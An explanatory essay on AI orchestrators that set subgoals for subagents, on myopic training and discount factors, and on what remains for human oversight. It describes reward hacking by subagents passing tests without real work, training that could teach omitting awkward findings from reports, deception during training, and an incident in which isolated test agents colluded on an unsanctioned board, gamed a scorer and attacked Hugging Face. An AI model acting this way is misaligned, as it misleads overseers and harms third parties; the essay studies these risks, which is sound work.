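# AI orchestrators that set subgoals for subagents, and what remains for human oversight

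## Who sets the subgoals when AI agents direct other agents

An AI orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, starts other AI agents, called subagents, to do one part each, and decides what to do with the results they report. The result a subagent has to reach is its subgoal, and the text and files that come with the subgoal are its brief. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an orchestrator in a commercial product by June 2025. By 2026, both Anthropic and the coding startup Cursor were using hundreds of subagents on single projects. The person who wanted a long job done used to divide it into shorter ones. In these systems, the orchestrator does most of the dividing, and the person states an overall goal or approves a plan.

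### Agents, steps and context windows

These agents run on language models, programs that take in text and write a continuation of it. Developers train a model on a very large body of writing and then, usually, train it further by reinforcement learning. In this further training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The reward may come after every action or only at the end of a long task.

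On its own, a language model only writes text. A developer makes it an agent by running it in a loop inside other software. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls this software the harness. In each turn of the loop, called a step, the model reads what has happened so far and writes what to do next. Often it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as search the web or run a command. The harness executes the request and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

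Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task from the size of the context window, which people often confuse. They define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions between its start and completion. A task can need thousands of decisions and still fit within a small window if the harness summarises or discards material along the way. Training or instructions select an agent's choices for their consequences, and the agent's horizon is how far ahead those consequences lie. The two horizons can differ. When an orchestrator splits a task of ten thousand decisions into two hundred subtasks of fifty, the task's horizon is still ten thousand decisions, but no subagent sees more than fifty of them.

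### One migration under three arrangements

Suppose a firm wants to move its billing software to a new database. The software keeps customer records, calculates what each customer owes every month, and sends the invoices. Somebody has to copy the records, rewrite the code that reads them, check that the new system produces the same invoices as the old one, and switch over. The work involves large decisions, such as whether to run both databases side by side for a month before switching off the old one, and small ones, such as whether to round every line of an invoice to the cent or only the total, which the old code handles inconsistently.

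With human-written subtasks, an engineer at the firm writes every brief. She tells one agent to copy the customer table, looks at the copy, then tells another to rewrite the late-fee calculation and looks at the result. She continues this way through about forty subtasks. An agent may take dozens of steps within a subtask, but it never chooses the next subtask. The month of side-by-side running happens because she planned it. She also has a fair chance of learning about the rounding problem, since she reads each result before writing the next brief.

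With approved milestones, an orchestrator reads the old code, proposes a plan with five milestones and waits for the engineer's consent. Consenting to the proposed division of the work before any agent carries it out is called plan approval. The orchestrator then writes the forty briefs. The engineer can insist on the side-by-side month because it is in the plan. The rounding rule almost certainly isn't in the plan, so the orchestrator settles it in a brief or a subagent settles it while writing code.

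If the engineer sets only the goal, she asks for billing to be on the new database by the end of the quarter with no wrong invoices, and she reviews the outcome. The orchestrator decides everything else, including what counts as a wrong invoice and whether running both databases in parallel for a month is worth the time when the deadline is close.

These arrangements differ in who considers anything beyond the late fees when writing the brief for a subagent working on them. The subagent could receive the same brief, word for word, under all of the arrangements, and might be unable to tell whether a person or a program wrote it.

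### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's Research feature is close to the goal-only case. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a lead agent (the orchestrator) plans an approach to the user's question and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system truncates anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts subagents, typically three to five at a time. Each one searches on its own, judges what it finds and returns a condensed version. The lead agent reads the findings and decides whether the question needs more work. If so, it can start more subagents or change its strategy. A final agent matches the claims with their sources, and the user gets a report. Anthropic doesn't describe any point at which the user approves how the work is divided.

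At first, the lead agent wrote poor briefs. Given a question about the semiconductor shortage, it passed on little more than the topic, so one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries. Anthropic's engineers addressed these problems by changing the prompt, the standing instructions that the lead agent reads. The new prompt required every brief to contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. It also included rules of thumb for effort: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

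So people shape the subgoals in this system by writing a general policy for dividing any question, but nobody reads a particular division before the subagents act on it. Moonshot AI went a step further and used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator in its Kimi system to delegate. In the 2025 design, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not correct a poor subgoal while they were running.

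Anthropic reports that a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. Its post does not include the two scores behind that percentage. In one example, the task was to identify all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answer by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

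Multi-agent systems also used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and that token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic takes this as support for the design, since separate context windows let a system use more tokens on one question than a single agent can. That's reasonable, but Anthropic reports no comparison at equal token use, so it's unclear how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing the question well and how much came from using more tokens.

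These figures all come from the developer and are for 2025 models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports a much smaller gap on BrowseComp, with 83.73% for its best single-agent configuration and 86.57% for a multi-agent one. The two comparisons don't establish a trend, because the tests differ and a single agent that already scores 84% leaves little room for improvement. Still, the 90.2% figure is a poor guide to what an orchestrator adds to a current model.

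### Cursor's planners and workers

In the 2025 post, Anthropic doubted that this pattern suited coding, because most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel and agents were not yet good at delegating to one another in real time. Seven months later, Wilson Lin of Cursor reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) on coding projects in which hundreds of agents worked at once.

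Lin's first design had no orchestrator. All agents had equal rank and shared a file in which each could see what the others were doing, claim a task and update its status. A lock on the file stopped two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. Lin then dropped the lock and let a write fail whenever the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but no agent took on a hard problem or saw a feature through from end to end. They made small, safe changes instead, and the work churned for long periods without progress.

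A hierarchy replaced this arrangement. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers take a task, work on it until it is done and submit their changes. A judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. The planners are orchestrators and the workers are subagents. Lin writes that workers do not coordinate with other workers or "worry about the big picture". When every agent was free to consider the project as a whole, none of them acted on it, so the new design made the whole project the sole responsibility of some agents and kept it from the rest.

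The main demonstration was a web browser written from scratch, with over a million lines of code produced in close to a week. The announcement drew scepticism because the project's automated checks were failing and it came without build instructions. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, built the browser after instructions appeared. It opened a working window and displayed legible pages, but with a garbled tab name and wrongly styled buttons on Google's home page. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes a Cursor engineer who would not "download it and delete Chrome today".

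In another of Lin's trials, which more closely resembles the billing migration, agents moved part of Cursor's own product from one web framework (Solid) to another (React). The work took more than three weeks and involved about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed the automated tests and early checks. Lin says it "still needs careful review", which would be a lot of work for anyone with a change this large.

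### What the developers have changed since

Both companies have published newer designs. A month after the browser post, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* described a version without the judge. A root planner is responsible for all of the user's instructions and writes no code. It can delegate part of them to a subplanner, which becomes responsible for that part and can divide it again. Workers have no information about the larger system. Each works on its own copy of the code, then sends the planner that assigned the task a report, called a handoff, covering what it did, its concerns and findings, and any departures from the task. Once a run had started, it needed no human intervention.

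The agents depended heavily on the instructions that people wrote beforehand. An early version of the browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin calls a failure of the initial specification. The agents also used outside software libraries they were supposed to avoid, until the instructions for a later run named the forbidden ones. In the same month, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* announced that its long-running agents were available to Ultra, Teams and Enterprise customers.

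By July 2026 the separation between planning and implementation had become stricter. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a design in which planners never implement and workers never plan. Planners must make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. Cursor tested the new system against the old by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. After four hours the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every configuration of the new system later reached 100%. People wrote the instructions and afterwards reviewed the code and the run for cheating and shortcuts. Cursor released one codebase, from a run with a single model in every role. Lin writes that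 it looks great at an initial glance and that nobody has analysed it more deeply by hand.

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* announced dynamic workflows in May 2026. Claude first writes its plan as a program, which then starts tens to hundreds of subagents in a session. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that this script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, whereas in older designs Claude decides turn by turn what to start next. A bundled research workflow does much the same job as the 2025 system and adds a vote on each claim. Anthropic also lists large migrations as a use. Its example is the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The port took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines, with 99.8% of the existing tests passing, but it was not yet in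 production at the time of the announcement.

This is a real change for the engineer with the billing software, because she can read a script before it runs. Her settings determine whether she is prompted to review it. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, she sees the planned phases before every run and can open the script, unless she has turned off the prompt for a saved workflow. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, the tool prompts her only at the first launch, and a further setting removes that prompt too. The launch announcement recommends auto mode for workflows. A user who follows this advice approves the milestones once and after that sets only the goal.

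Not every change has gone toward more delegation. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses. For moving a large codebase, however, it prefers workers that stay alive over many assignments and build up knowledge of their part of the system, rather than subagents that each do one bounded job and end. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), guidance from October, covers when to use fewer subagents and how to fold them into the main agent's loop. The subgoals then become steps that a single agent sets for itself, so a person still doesn't set them.

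### Why developers let an AI set the subgoals

Much of developers' case for AI orchestrators is a case for dividing the work, whether a person or an AI divides it. A single agent on a long project has to hold both the overall goal and the detail of the moment in one context window, and Lin thinks this is why such agents drift. He suspects that his system benefits more from relieving the context window than from working in parallel. Dividing the work also saves money, because only the planner needs to be an expensive model. In the SQLite test, the workers cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 filled both roles, and $411 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 carried out the tasks. Whole runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. But an engineer could in principle draw the same tree of tasks, give the leaves to the same cheap models, and get the clean context windows and most of the savings.

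Developers give two further arguments for having an orchestrator set the subgoals instead of a person. The first is that nobody can know the subtasks in advance. Anthropic says that in research, each finding changes what to look for next, so a fixed path does not work. Lin found the same problem with code. In a version that did all its planning at the start, some agents went in useless directions and could not correct themselves until the next round. A person can also revise a plan, but the agents have to wait while she does.

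The other argument is volume. Cursor's browser project peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour, and no one writes briefs at that rate. But the number of pieces depends partly on the system that divides the work, which weakens the argument. In the SQLite test with the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new one, and the new one did better. Lin considers most of the old system's activity busywork. Even so, the new system made about eight commits a minute. One brief may lead to many commits, but a person who had to write every brief would very likely slow such a system down.

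Neither Anthropic's account nor Lin's includes a direct comparison with briefs written by people for the same task, using the same models and budget. The closest case is an early stage of the browser project, when an agent drew up a graph of the major tasks and people started the agents by hand and nudged them when they stopped. The agents got more done, but the results were hardly better. Lin attributes this to the agents being unable to communicate with one another or give feedback on the project as a whole, so the result is not evidence about how well subgoals written by a person would work. There is decent evidence that a hierarchy works better than agents of equal rank on large coding projects, but the case for putting an AI at the top rests mostly on speed and convenience.

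Speed and convenience may be reason enough for developers to let orchestrators set subgoals, and in that case the billing firm ends up somewhere between approving milestones and giving only a goal. Its subagents know about late fees or customer tables but not about the quarter's deadline. Yet someone has to plan, well before the switch, to run both databases for a month. Has narrowing the subagents' view removed this long-range planning from the system, or only moved it to the orchestrator? And what can the engineer still decide, see and stop when she no longer writes the briefs and has time to read only a few of them?

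## What would make a subagent myopic

People who call a subagent "short-horizon" may mean several different things, and only one of them concerns the consequences that shaped its choices. In the billing migration, the subagent that rewrites the late-fee calculation isn't told about the quarter's deadline and stops running within the hour. Those facts don't show that it can't be working toward anything beyond late fees.

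### A short task, a narrow brief, no memory, or myopic training

The subagent's task may be short. Rewriting the late-fee calculation takes perhaps thirty steps, while the whole migration takes thousands. The brief may be narrow, with the old late-fee code, a description of the new tables and some tests, but nothing about invoices or the switch-over. The subagent may keep no memory of the task, because the harness discards its context window after it reports back. Or its training may have rewarded only the present step or subtask, so that later events never affected its score.

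A subagent is myopic if its developer selected or trained it only for the result of the present step or subtask, not for what follows from it. An engineer can configure the harness to give a subagent a short task and a narrow brief and to discard its memory, but these settings don't make it myopic. Myopia comes from training, which the engineer can't control because the developer finished it before she used the model.

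Suppose the developer trained the model on whole migrations and gave it a single reward at the end, when all the invoices matched. Training would have reinforced the kinds of action that tended to appear in successful migrations. One of these might be leaving a warning about an oddity in the old code in a shared notes file for later agents. The firm now gives this model the late-fee brief, where the old code rounds inconsistently and the tests don't check rounding. A subagent trained only on test results would have no reason to act on this. The model trained on whole migrations may well write the warning, even though the brief doesn't ask for it and the harness will have deleted the subagent's context by the time anyone reads it. So a subagent with a short task, a narrow brief and no memory can still make choices that reflect the needs of later subtasks.

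The engineer would be glad of this habit. But migrations that stopped for human questions tended to run out of time, so the training might also have taught the model to leave awkward findings out of its reports, which she would like less.

In reinforcement learning, developers can control how much later rewards count through a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1. Training then favours actions with a high discounted return:

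G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. Suppose the effort spent on the warning lowers the present reward by 0.1 but prevents a loss of 1 twenty steps later. With γ at 0.95, the later gain is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so training favours the warning. With γ at 0, the later gain is worth nothing, so training discourages the warning. A developer can also keep γ high and end the sum when the subtask ends. This makes the subagent myopic across subtasks but not across steps within a subtask, so it learns to plan over all thirty steps of the late-fee work but gets no reward for preventing a failure that would occur afterwards.

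### Why alignment researchers wanted myopic agents

Interest in myopia comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. A model could behave well during training so that people deploy it, and then pursue some other aim. Such deception gives up reward now for more later, so an agent that never makes that trade would seem to have no reason to deceive. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 essay co-written by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, starts from this hope and examines how it could fail. The essay distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. Rewarding only the present may produce a model that considers only the present, but it doesn't guarantee one, and the essay concedes that it is unclear what myopic cognition precisely is. In the comments, one participant doubts that rewarding behaviour can produce myopic cognition at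 all, and expects that developers will have to work on the model's internal mechanism.

Hubinger also saw a constructive use for myopia. Writing as evhub (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, he defended the idea that a model trained only on the question in front of it could still do well at long-range work. It would learn to imitate the answers of a hypothetical person who can delegate parts of any question to copies of himself. The obvious objection is that this moves the long-range planning, and any danger that comes with it, into whatever the model imitates. That objection is harder to dismiss for an orchestrator and its subagents, because there the planner is an actual program with a budget.

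### The argument from short subtasks

Lin gave Cursor's workers narrow tasks to get more done, not to make them safer. But the design suggests an argument about safety, with four premises:

1. Training selects a subagent only for how well it does its subtask.
2. While it runs, the subagent knows only its brief.
3. The subagent cannot affect later subtasks.
4. The subagent does not coordinate with other instances of the model.

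The conclusion is that the subagent doesn't work toward anything beyond its subtask.

Only the premise about training concerns what the subagent tends to do. The others concern what it could do if it tended to look further ahead, so they describe containment rather than myopia. Containment is still useful, because a far-sighted agent can't do much harm if it has no information, can't act on anything and can't communicate. But containment has to be much more reliable if the training premise is false.

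### Training only for the subtask

A developer could make a subagent myopic, or close to it, by training it only on short coding tasks and scoring each one by its own tests. Moonshot froze the subagents while it trained Kimi's orchestrator, so at least that training run could not adjust them to the outcome of the whole task.

But the subagent often runs the same model as the orchestrator. Cursor tried GPT-5.5 in both roles in its SQLite test. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang et al., 2026) describes a harness for everyday work and study tasks in which one model divides the request into up to six subtasks, carries them out in order and checks the result. When that model takes on a subtask, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) still contain whatever it learned from long tasks. Developers also have a commercial reason to train for long tasks. Lin found GPT-5.2 models much better at extended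 autonomous work than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Cursor now picks the model best suited to each role.

None of this proves that a model trained on long tasks keeps a long horizon when given a short task. It may treat the brief as the whole job, particularly if its training also included many short tasks. Neither Lin nor Zheng and colleagues report testing this. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by showing a few hundred subagents the rounding oddity and counting the warnings.

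A subagent that works for a hundred steps can learn to use early steps to prepare for later ones, even if its developer trained it only on its own subtask, because with γ at 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its value. OneDayAgent permits up to 200 turns of the agent loop, although the full system averaged only about 52 tool calls per task. Runs of this length leave room for reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if he understood it. The late-fee subagent could spend forty steps finding out how the tests work and then write code that passes them without calculating any fees, all without pursuing any goal beyond its own subtask. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that an agent can be myopic about any goal, so knowing that it is myopic is not enough to know that it is safe.

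A stricter developer might set γ to 0 and reward every step separately. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that even this can fail. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it does behave that way. Setting γ to 0 is an attempt to hide the incentive to invest in the future, which is still present.

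Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it defects or cooperates, and the reward depends on this choice and the one before:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward immediately, but cooperating gives 1 more at the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets -1/2. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return whenever the discount factor γ is above 1/2. When γ is 0, the agent should always defect, and agents trained with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm almost always learned to do so.

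Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the procedure periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They left γ at 0 for every agent and didn't change the rewards. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, partly because the copying favoured those whose earlier moves had set them up for a good score. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, went wrong even without copying, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last move mostly sees the rewards for repeated moves, which are 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting, so it estimates defection to be worse than it is.

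If a developer trains workers on separate subtasks and then keeps whichever version produced the best finished projects, they have added an outer loop of selection much like the copying step, probably without realizing it. It is unknown how strong the effect would be in a language model, because the agent in the dilemma had only one adjustable number.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment during training so that each learner's investments benefit a different learner. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without population-based training, except in some small populations with very frequent copying, where it still reached 20%. The remedy did not work in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation. Deleting a subagent's context after each subtask looks similar, but deleting it only in deployment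 is too late because the habits are already in the weights.

### Knowing only the brief

A subagent can hardly work toward a deadline it doesn't know about. The late-fee brief needn't mention the deadline, the month of side-by-side running or even the firm's name, and Cursor's newer workers get no information about the larger system. If subagents really knew only what they were told, even a far-sighted one would have no specific long-term outcome to plan for.

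But a usable brief reveals a lot about the larger project. A subagent that receives the old code, the new table definitions and an instruction to match the old results to the cent can infer that somebody is replacing a billing system and that other agents are probably working on the rest. Models are fairly good at related inferences. Zheng and colleagues ran the OneDayAgent harness on a benchmark of 104 everyday tasks, some of which require the agent to work out unstated rules from the supplied materials and apply them to something new. On those tasks, the harness scored 0.821 out of 1 with GLM-5.2, 0.806 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and between 0.608 and 0.649 with three Qwen models. These scores are evidence of a general ability, but they don't measure how often a subagent guesses the project it belongs to. The tasks required inferring rules from a user's documents rather than the purpose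 behind a brief, and the model had the user's full request.

Because agents on long tasks tend to drop requirements they read early on, the OneDayAgent harness retains the original request when it compresses the rest of the context, and it checks the finished product against that request. With GLM-5.2, dividing the task raised the overall score from 0.771 to 0.804, and adding the final check raised it to 0.821. Developers who want good results therefore have some reason to tell subagents more than the minimum. They also have a safety reason, because a subagent that can't see the larger goal can't notice if that goal is harmful.

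In theory, a myopic agent can behave like a far-sighted one if it doesn't know its position in time. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with a button that gives it 1 point now and takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that counts only its present reward should press the button if it knows it is at an early step. If it doesn't know its step and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, the expected loss exceeds the gain and it should leave the button alone. The essay applies the same reasoning to a model that might deceive people because it can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. This reasoning assumes that the agent calculates expected rewards over its possible positions in time, which is a strong assumption for a subagent working on late fees.

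### Leaving later subtasks alone

In theory, a subagent's influence ends with its report. This may be nearly true of one that looks up a single fact and returns a sentence.

A subagent that writes files can affect what other agents do later. The firm starts the late-fee subagent to change code that other agents will use. In the browser project, hundreds of Lin's workers submitted changes to the same branch, the shared copy of the code. Lin had built an integrator role for quality control and for resolving conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. In OneDayAgent, later subtasks can read the answers and files from earlier ones, but the harness doesn't pass on the detailed record of how the model produced them. So if the late-fee subagent leaves a comment in the code that rounding must stay as it is, the subagent that later works on invoices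 will see the comment without the reasoning behind it, and may well follow it.

Even a perfectly myopic subagent would affect later subtasks through its files, though by accident. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own earlier behaviour, and they stress that such shifts can be harmless or even desirable. In their news simulation, recommending an article always raised the reader's interest in similar ones, whatever the training method. Population-based training made readers' interests drift faster and further, because it revealed the incentive to make readers more predictable. The extra drift appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not discover this opportunity. The simulation is highly simplified, but the same distinction applies to subagents. Their files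 can affect later subtasks, and training determines whether they learn to use that effect for a purpose.

A developer can narrow the channel by giving each worker its own copy of the code, as Cursor's later design does, and by reviewing changes before merging them. But a useful subagent's output has to reach someone, so this premise can't be strictly true of it. In practice, the argument relies instead on the claim that training never rewarded subagents for what happened later.

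### Working without the other instances

Coordination seems the easiest thing to rule out, because the harness can start each subagent in a separate environment with no way to message the others. Coordination is also hard to achieve even when developers want it, as Lin found with his agents of equal rank.

One theoretical worry is that separate instances could coordinate without communicating. In another version of the button story in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button gives the agent 1 point now and takes 10 from its successor. If every instance presses, each ends up with −9, and if none does, each gets 0. An instance that expects its predecessor to reason exactly as it does may conclude that it will end up with 0 if it refrains and −9 if it presses, and so refrain. Subagents that run the same model are about as alike as reasoners can be. One reader objected in a comment on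 the essay that the usual reinforcement-learning methods teach agents to defect in such situations. The reader expected collusion mainly where training selects among whole agents, as population-based training does. Neither the essay nor the comment offers evidence from language models.

Evidence about real agents comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but the isolation failed. Two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR investigated the incident with a colleague from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message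 board. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Each of these agents had its own task from the test rather than a share of a common project, and METR describes no orchestrator that OpenAI had put in charge of them, so they were not an orchestrator's subagents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company allows agents to delegate to each other in a fraction of its training and evaluation runs and intends to keep them separate in most. The incident is therefore not evidence that orchestrators cause or prevent collusion among subagents.

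A hierarchy formed without anyone at OpenAI asking for one. One agent with a large remaining budget took over another's notes and began sending out work. METR estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often delegated parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agent runs that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents were the primary coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

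Each agent's own task is enough to explain much of the cooperation. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that its models had never solved. Agents with impossible tasks all stood to gain from a general way to fool the automated scorer. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 showed a wish to help other agents.

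Some agents went further and ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the rest. Many of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves or had little budget left, so they had little to lose. At least one still had a very large budget, and others persuaded it to agree to end its run early. This is some evidence against the idea that an agent will work only toward its assigned task.

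METR's account has its own limits. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to AI agents. These agents made errors, which the investigators sometimes caught late, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran one unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and many worked for days. A thirty-step subagent in a commercial product is very different, and this incident is not a sound basis for estimating how often agents collude.

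The origin of the behaviour may be more relevant to orchestrated systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first tried to leave a message for others during a training run on May 12, two months before the attack. OpenAI believes such communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, in which models learn to delegate and communicate on shared tasks. METR heard a similar suggestion from a researcher but did not investigate it. If OpenAI is right, the absence of an orchestrator in July is less reassuring than it looks, because developers who want good orchestrators and subagents give their models that kind of training.

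## How far ahead an orchestrator plans

In the billing migration, the orchestrator writes about forty briefs, and each subagent takes roughly thirty steps to carry one out. The task is therefore about forty decisions long for the orchestrator and about 1,200 steps long for the whole system. It lasts most of a quarter, largely because both databases have to run side by side for a month. During that month, the orchestrator makes one decision and the subagents take almost no steps, since they have little to do except compare invoices now and then.

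### Decisions, steps and calendar time

An orchestrator's planning horizon can be measured in decisions, environment steps or calendar time (hours or weeks). Decisions are the orchestrator's own later choices, such as which brief to write next. Environment steps are the actions any agent in the system takes along the way, such as editing a file or running a test.

Researchers who build orchestrators often measure how far ahead they plan by counting decisions. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an "orchestration horizon" as the maximum number of rounds the orchestrator has for a task. In each round, the orchestrator either starts a subagent or submits the final answer. A subagent often runs for dozens of steps before it reports, so a limit of ten rounds can allow several hundred steps. The round limit alone can therefore make the orchestrator's plans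 look shorter than they are.

Calendar time can differ from both counts. An orchestrator might take a thousand steps in ten minutes and then wait thirty days in a single step. Calendar time matters to the engineer because it determines whether she has time to intervene, but none of the training methods described below measures time in days.

### Managers and workers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers studied choices of different durations long before language models. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999), defines an option as a course of action with a set of situations in which an agent may start it, a rule for choosing actions while it runs (its policy), and a probability of stopping in each situation. Rewriting the late-fee calculation fits this definition. The orchestrator can start it once the customer table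 exists in the new database, the subagent's behaviour is the policy, and the option ends when the tests pass or the budget runs out.

An agent that runs each option to its end decides again only when that option finishes, so its decisions may be three steps apart or three hundred. Sutton and his co-authors showed that standard learning methods still work if they account for each option's duration. After an option that lasted k steps, the learner adds up the discounted rewards it collected along the way, then adds γᵏ times the value of the situation it reached.

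In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton trained a hierarchy of managers on a maze. The top manager handled the whole maze, and each level below handled smaller regions. Under their rule of reward hiding, a manager rewards a worker for carrying out a command, whether or not the command helps the manager satisfy its own superior. Under a second rule, information hiding, a worker doesn't receive its manager's goal, and a manager doesn't receive details finer than its own scale. The hierarchy explored the maze more efficiently than ordinary Q-learning.

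Under feudal rules, the late-fee subagent would earn its full reward for reproducing the old late fees, even if the orchestrator should have asked for corrected ones. It would gain nothing by guessing what the migration needed and doing that instead. Such rules should make workers myopic across subtasks and leave any longer planning to the managers. Systems built on language models follow these rules only in part. A brief doesn't completely hide the larger goal, and the methods for training orchestrators described below leave the subagents unchanged rather than training them to obey.

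### The discount on a single decision

The options framework also lets us calculate how far ahead training pushes an orchestrator to look. In the discounted return G, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its value.

Suppose that every subtask lasts exactly k steps. Let R₀ stand for the rewards of the opening subtask, discounted from its start:

R₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁

Define R₁ in the same way for the next subtask, R₂ for the one after it, and so on. The next subtask starts k steps later, so all of its rewards carry an extra factor of γᵏ. Grouping the rewards this way gives

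G = R₀ + γᵏR₁ + (γᵏ)²R₂ + (γᵏ)³R₃ + …

The total is the same, but it is now written as the return of an agent that makes one decision per subtask and discounts by γᵏ per decision.

A common measure of how far an agent looks ahead is the sum of its discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, an undivided agent has a horizon of 100 steps. If an orchestrator's subtasks last 20 steps, its discount per decision is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818, and its horizon is 1/(1 − 0.818), or about 5.5 decisions. Each decision covers 20 steps, so that comes to about 110 steps. Other subtask lengths, with the same γ of 0.99 per step, give similar horizons in steps:

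| Steps per subtask | Discount per decision | Horizon in decisions | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undivided agent) | 0.990 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 10.5 | 105 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 5.5 | 110 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 2.5 | 127 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.6 | 158 |

The horizon in steps rises slightly because this calculation gives every step of a subtask the same weight as its first step. Apart from that, dividing the task hardly changes how far ahead rewards count. An orchestrator with a horizon of two or three decisions may be looking as far ahead as an agent that makes a hundred small decisions.

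An orchestrator can also plan much further ahead if the developer treats each delegation as a single step and applies the usual discount factor of 0.99 to it. Its horizon is then 100 decisions, or 2,000 steps if each subtask takes 20. Even a discount factor as low as 0.5 per decision gives a horizon of two decisions, or 200 steps if each subtask takes 100. To tell whether an orchestrator is short-sighted, a developer therefore needs to know the length of its subtasks as well as its discount factor.

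Some designs let the orchestrator make decisions in the middle of a subtask. In Feng and colleagues' design, a subagent can pause and ask for a change to its subgoal, context, tools or budget. If these requests led the orchestrator to decide every 10 steps instead of every 20, its horizon would nearly double when counted in decisions, from 5.5 to 10.5, but would fall slightly when counted in steps.

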